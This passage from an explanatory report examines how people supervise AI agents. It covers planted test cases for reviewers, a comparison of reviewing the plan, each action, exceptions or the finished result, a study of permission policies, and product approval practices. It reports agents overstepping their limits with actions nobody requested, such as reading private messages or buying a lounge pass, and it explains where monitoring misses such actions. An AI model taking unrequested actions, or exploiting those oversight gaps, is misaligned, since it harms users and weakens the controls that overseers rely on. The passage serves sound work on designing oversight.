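Companies could test reviewers by adding known harmful cases to the queue, much as Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. This would measure how many harmful cases each reviewer misses, which approval rates can't. Two planted cases a day would also give reviewers practice, raising the number of harmful stops in the original queue from 0.9 to 2.9 a day. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones, and it's unclear whether they would keep reviewers alert for months.

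### Choosing what to review

A person can review the plan before the run, each action during it, only the exceptions, or the finished result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes checking at the end as the dominant approach in the agents of its time. This interrupts the person least, but it comes too late to stop a mistaken payment. The table compares the four approaches.

| What the person reviews | What the person sees | What can get past |
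|---|---|---|
| The plan | All the steps and branches, before anything has happened | A missing branch, or a false value that the agent reads later |
| Each action | The actual amount, recipient or command | A step that is missing, or a bad action late in a long series |
| Exceptions only | Cases that the plan or a classifier found unusual | A run that went wrong without triggering a stop |
| The finished result | What the agent produced | Harm already done, or a plausible mistake |

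Someone who reviewed the plan wouldn't see the forged account number on the invoice, but could see that the plan takes the number from the invoice and require that it come from the supplier records instead. That one correction would protect every later payment. Someone who reviewed each payment would see the number but would have to look it up every time. Someone who reviewed only exceptions would see it if the plan compared the invoice's number with the one in the supplier records and stopped when they differed.

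The freight charge is easier to catch as an exception at run time, when the amounts don't match and the case stops. A plan reviewer would have to notice a missing branch, which is hard for the same reason that the author forgot it. The paint company's second payments, made more than 120 days after the first, are hard to catch at any point because each payment looks normal by itself. A person or a plan would have to check the history to see that the company had already paid.

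Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent. In the experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The first group had to approve each action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant for approval. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

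| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Approve only what the model flags | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Write rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Reviewing only the flagged actions gave nearly as much protection as reviewing everything. This was a favourable test, though, because the model had flagged every unrequested action. Real classifiers miss some, and the user would never see those. Even in this test, seven of the ten flagged actions were unrequested and people still approved 46% of them, so reducing the number of harmless requests evidently doesn't guarantee that people will refuse the rest.

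The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A plan has the same weakness if its author handles every difficult situation with "ask a person". The author has foreseen the situation but left the decision to someone who will be busy when it comes up.

Some of the approvals in this experiment were reasonable. For example, most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but that does little harm. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

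Several products now require more human oversight for riskier actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions, while low-risk navigation may only need to be logged and checked later. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these may only reflect fatigue, and that users be able to reject a whole approach rather than one action at a time.

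An accounts department could combine these by reviewing the invoice plan thoroughly once, confirming payments above a certain amount and checking a sample of the rest. Much of the saving depends on reusing the plan. If the planner writes a new, roughly 200-line program for each invoice, the department has 1,000 programs to review every day, and nobody will read them.
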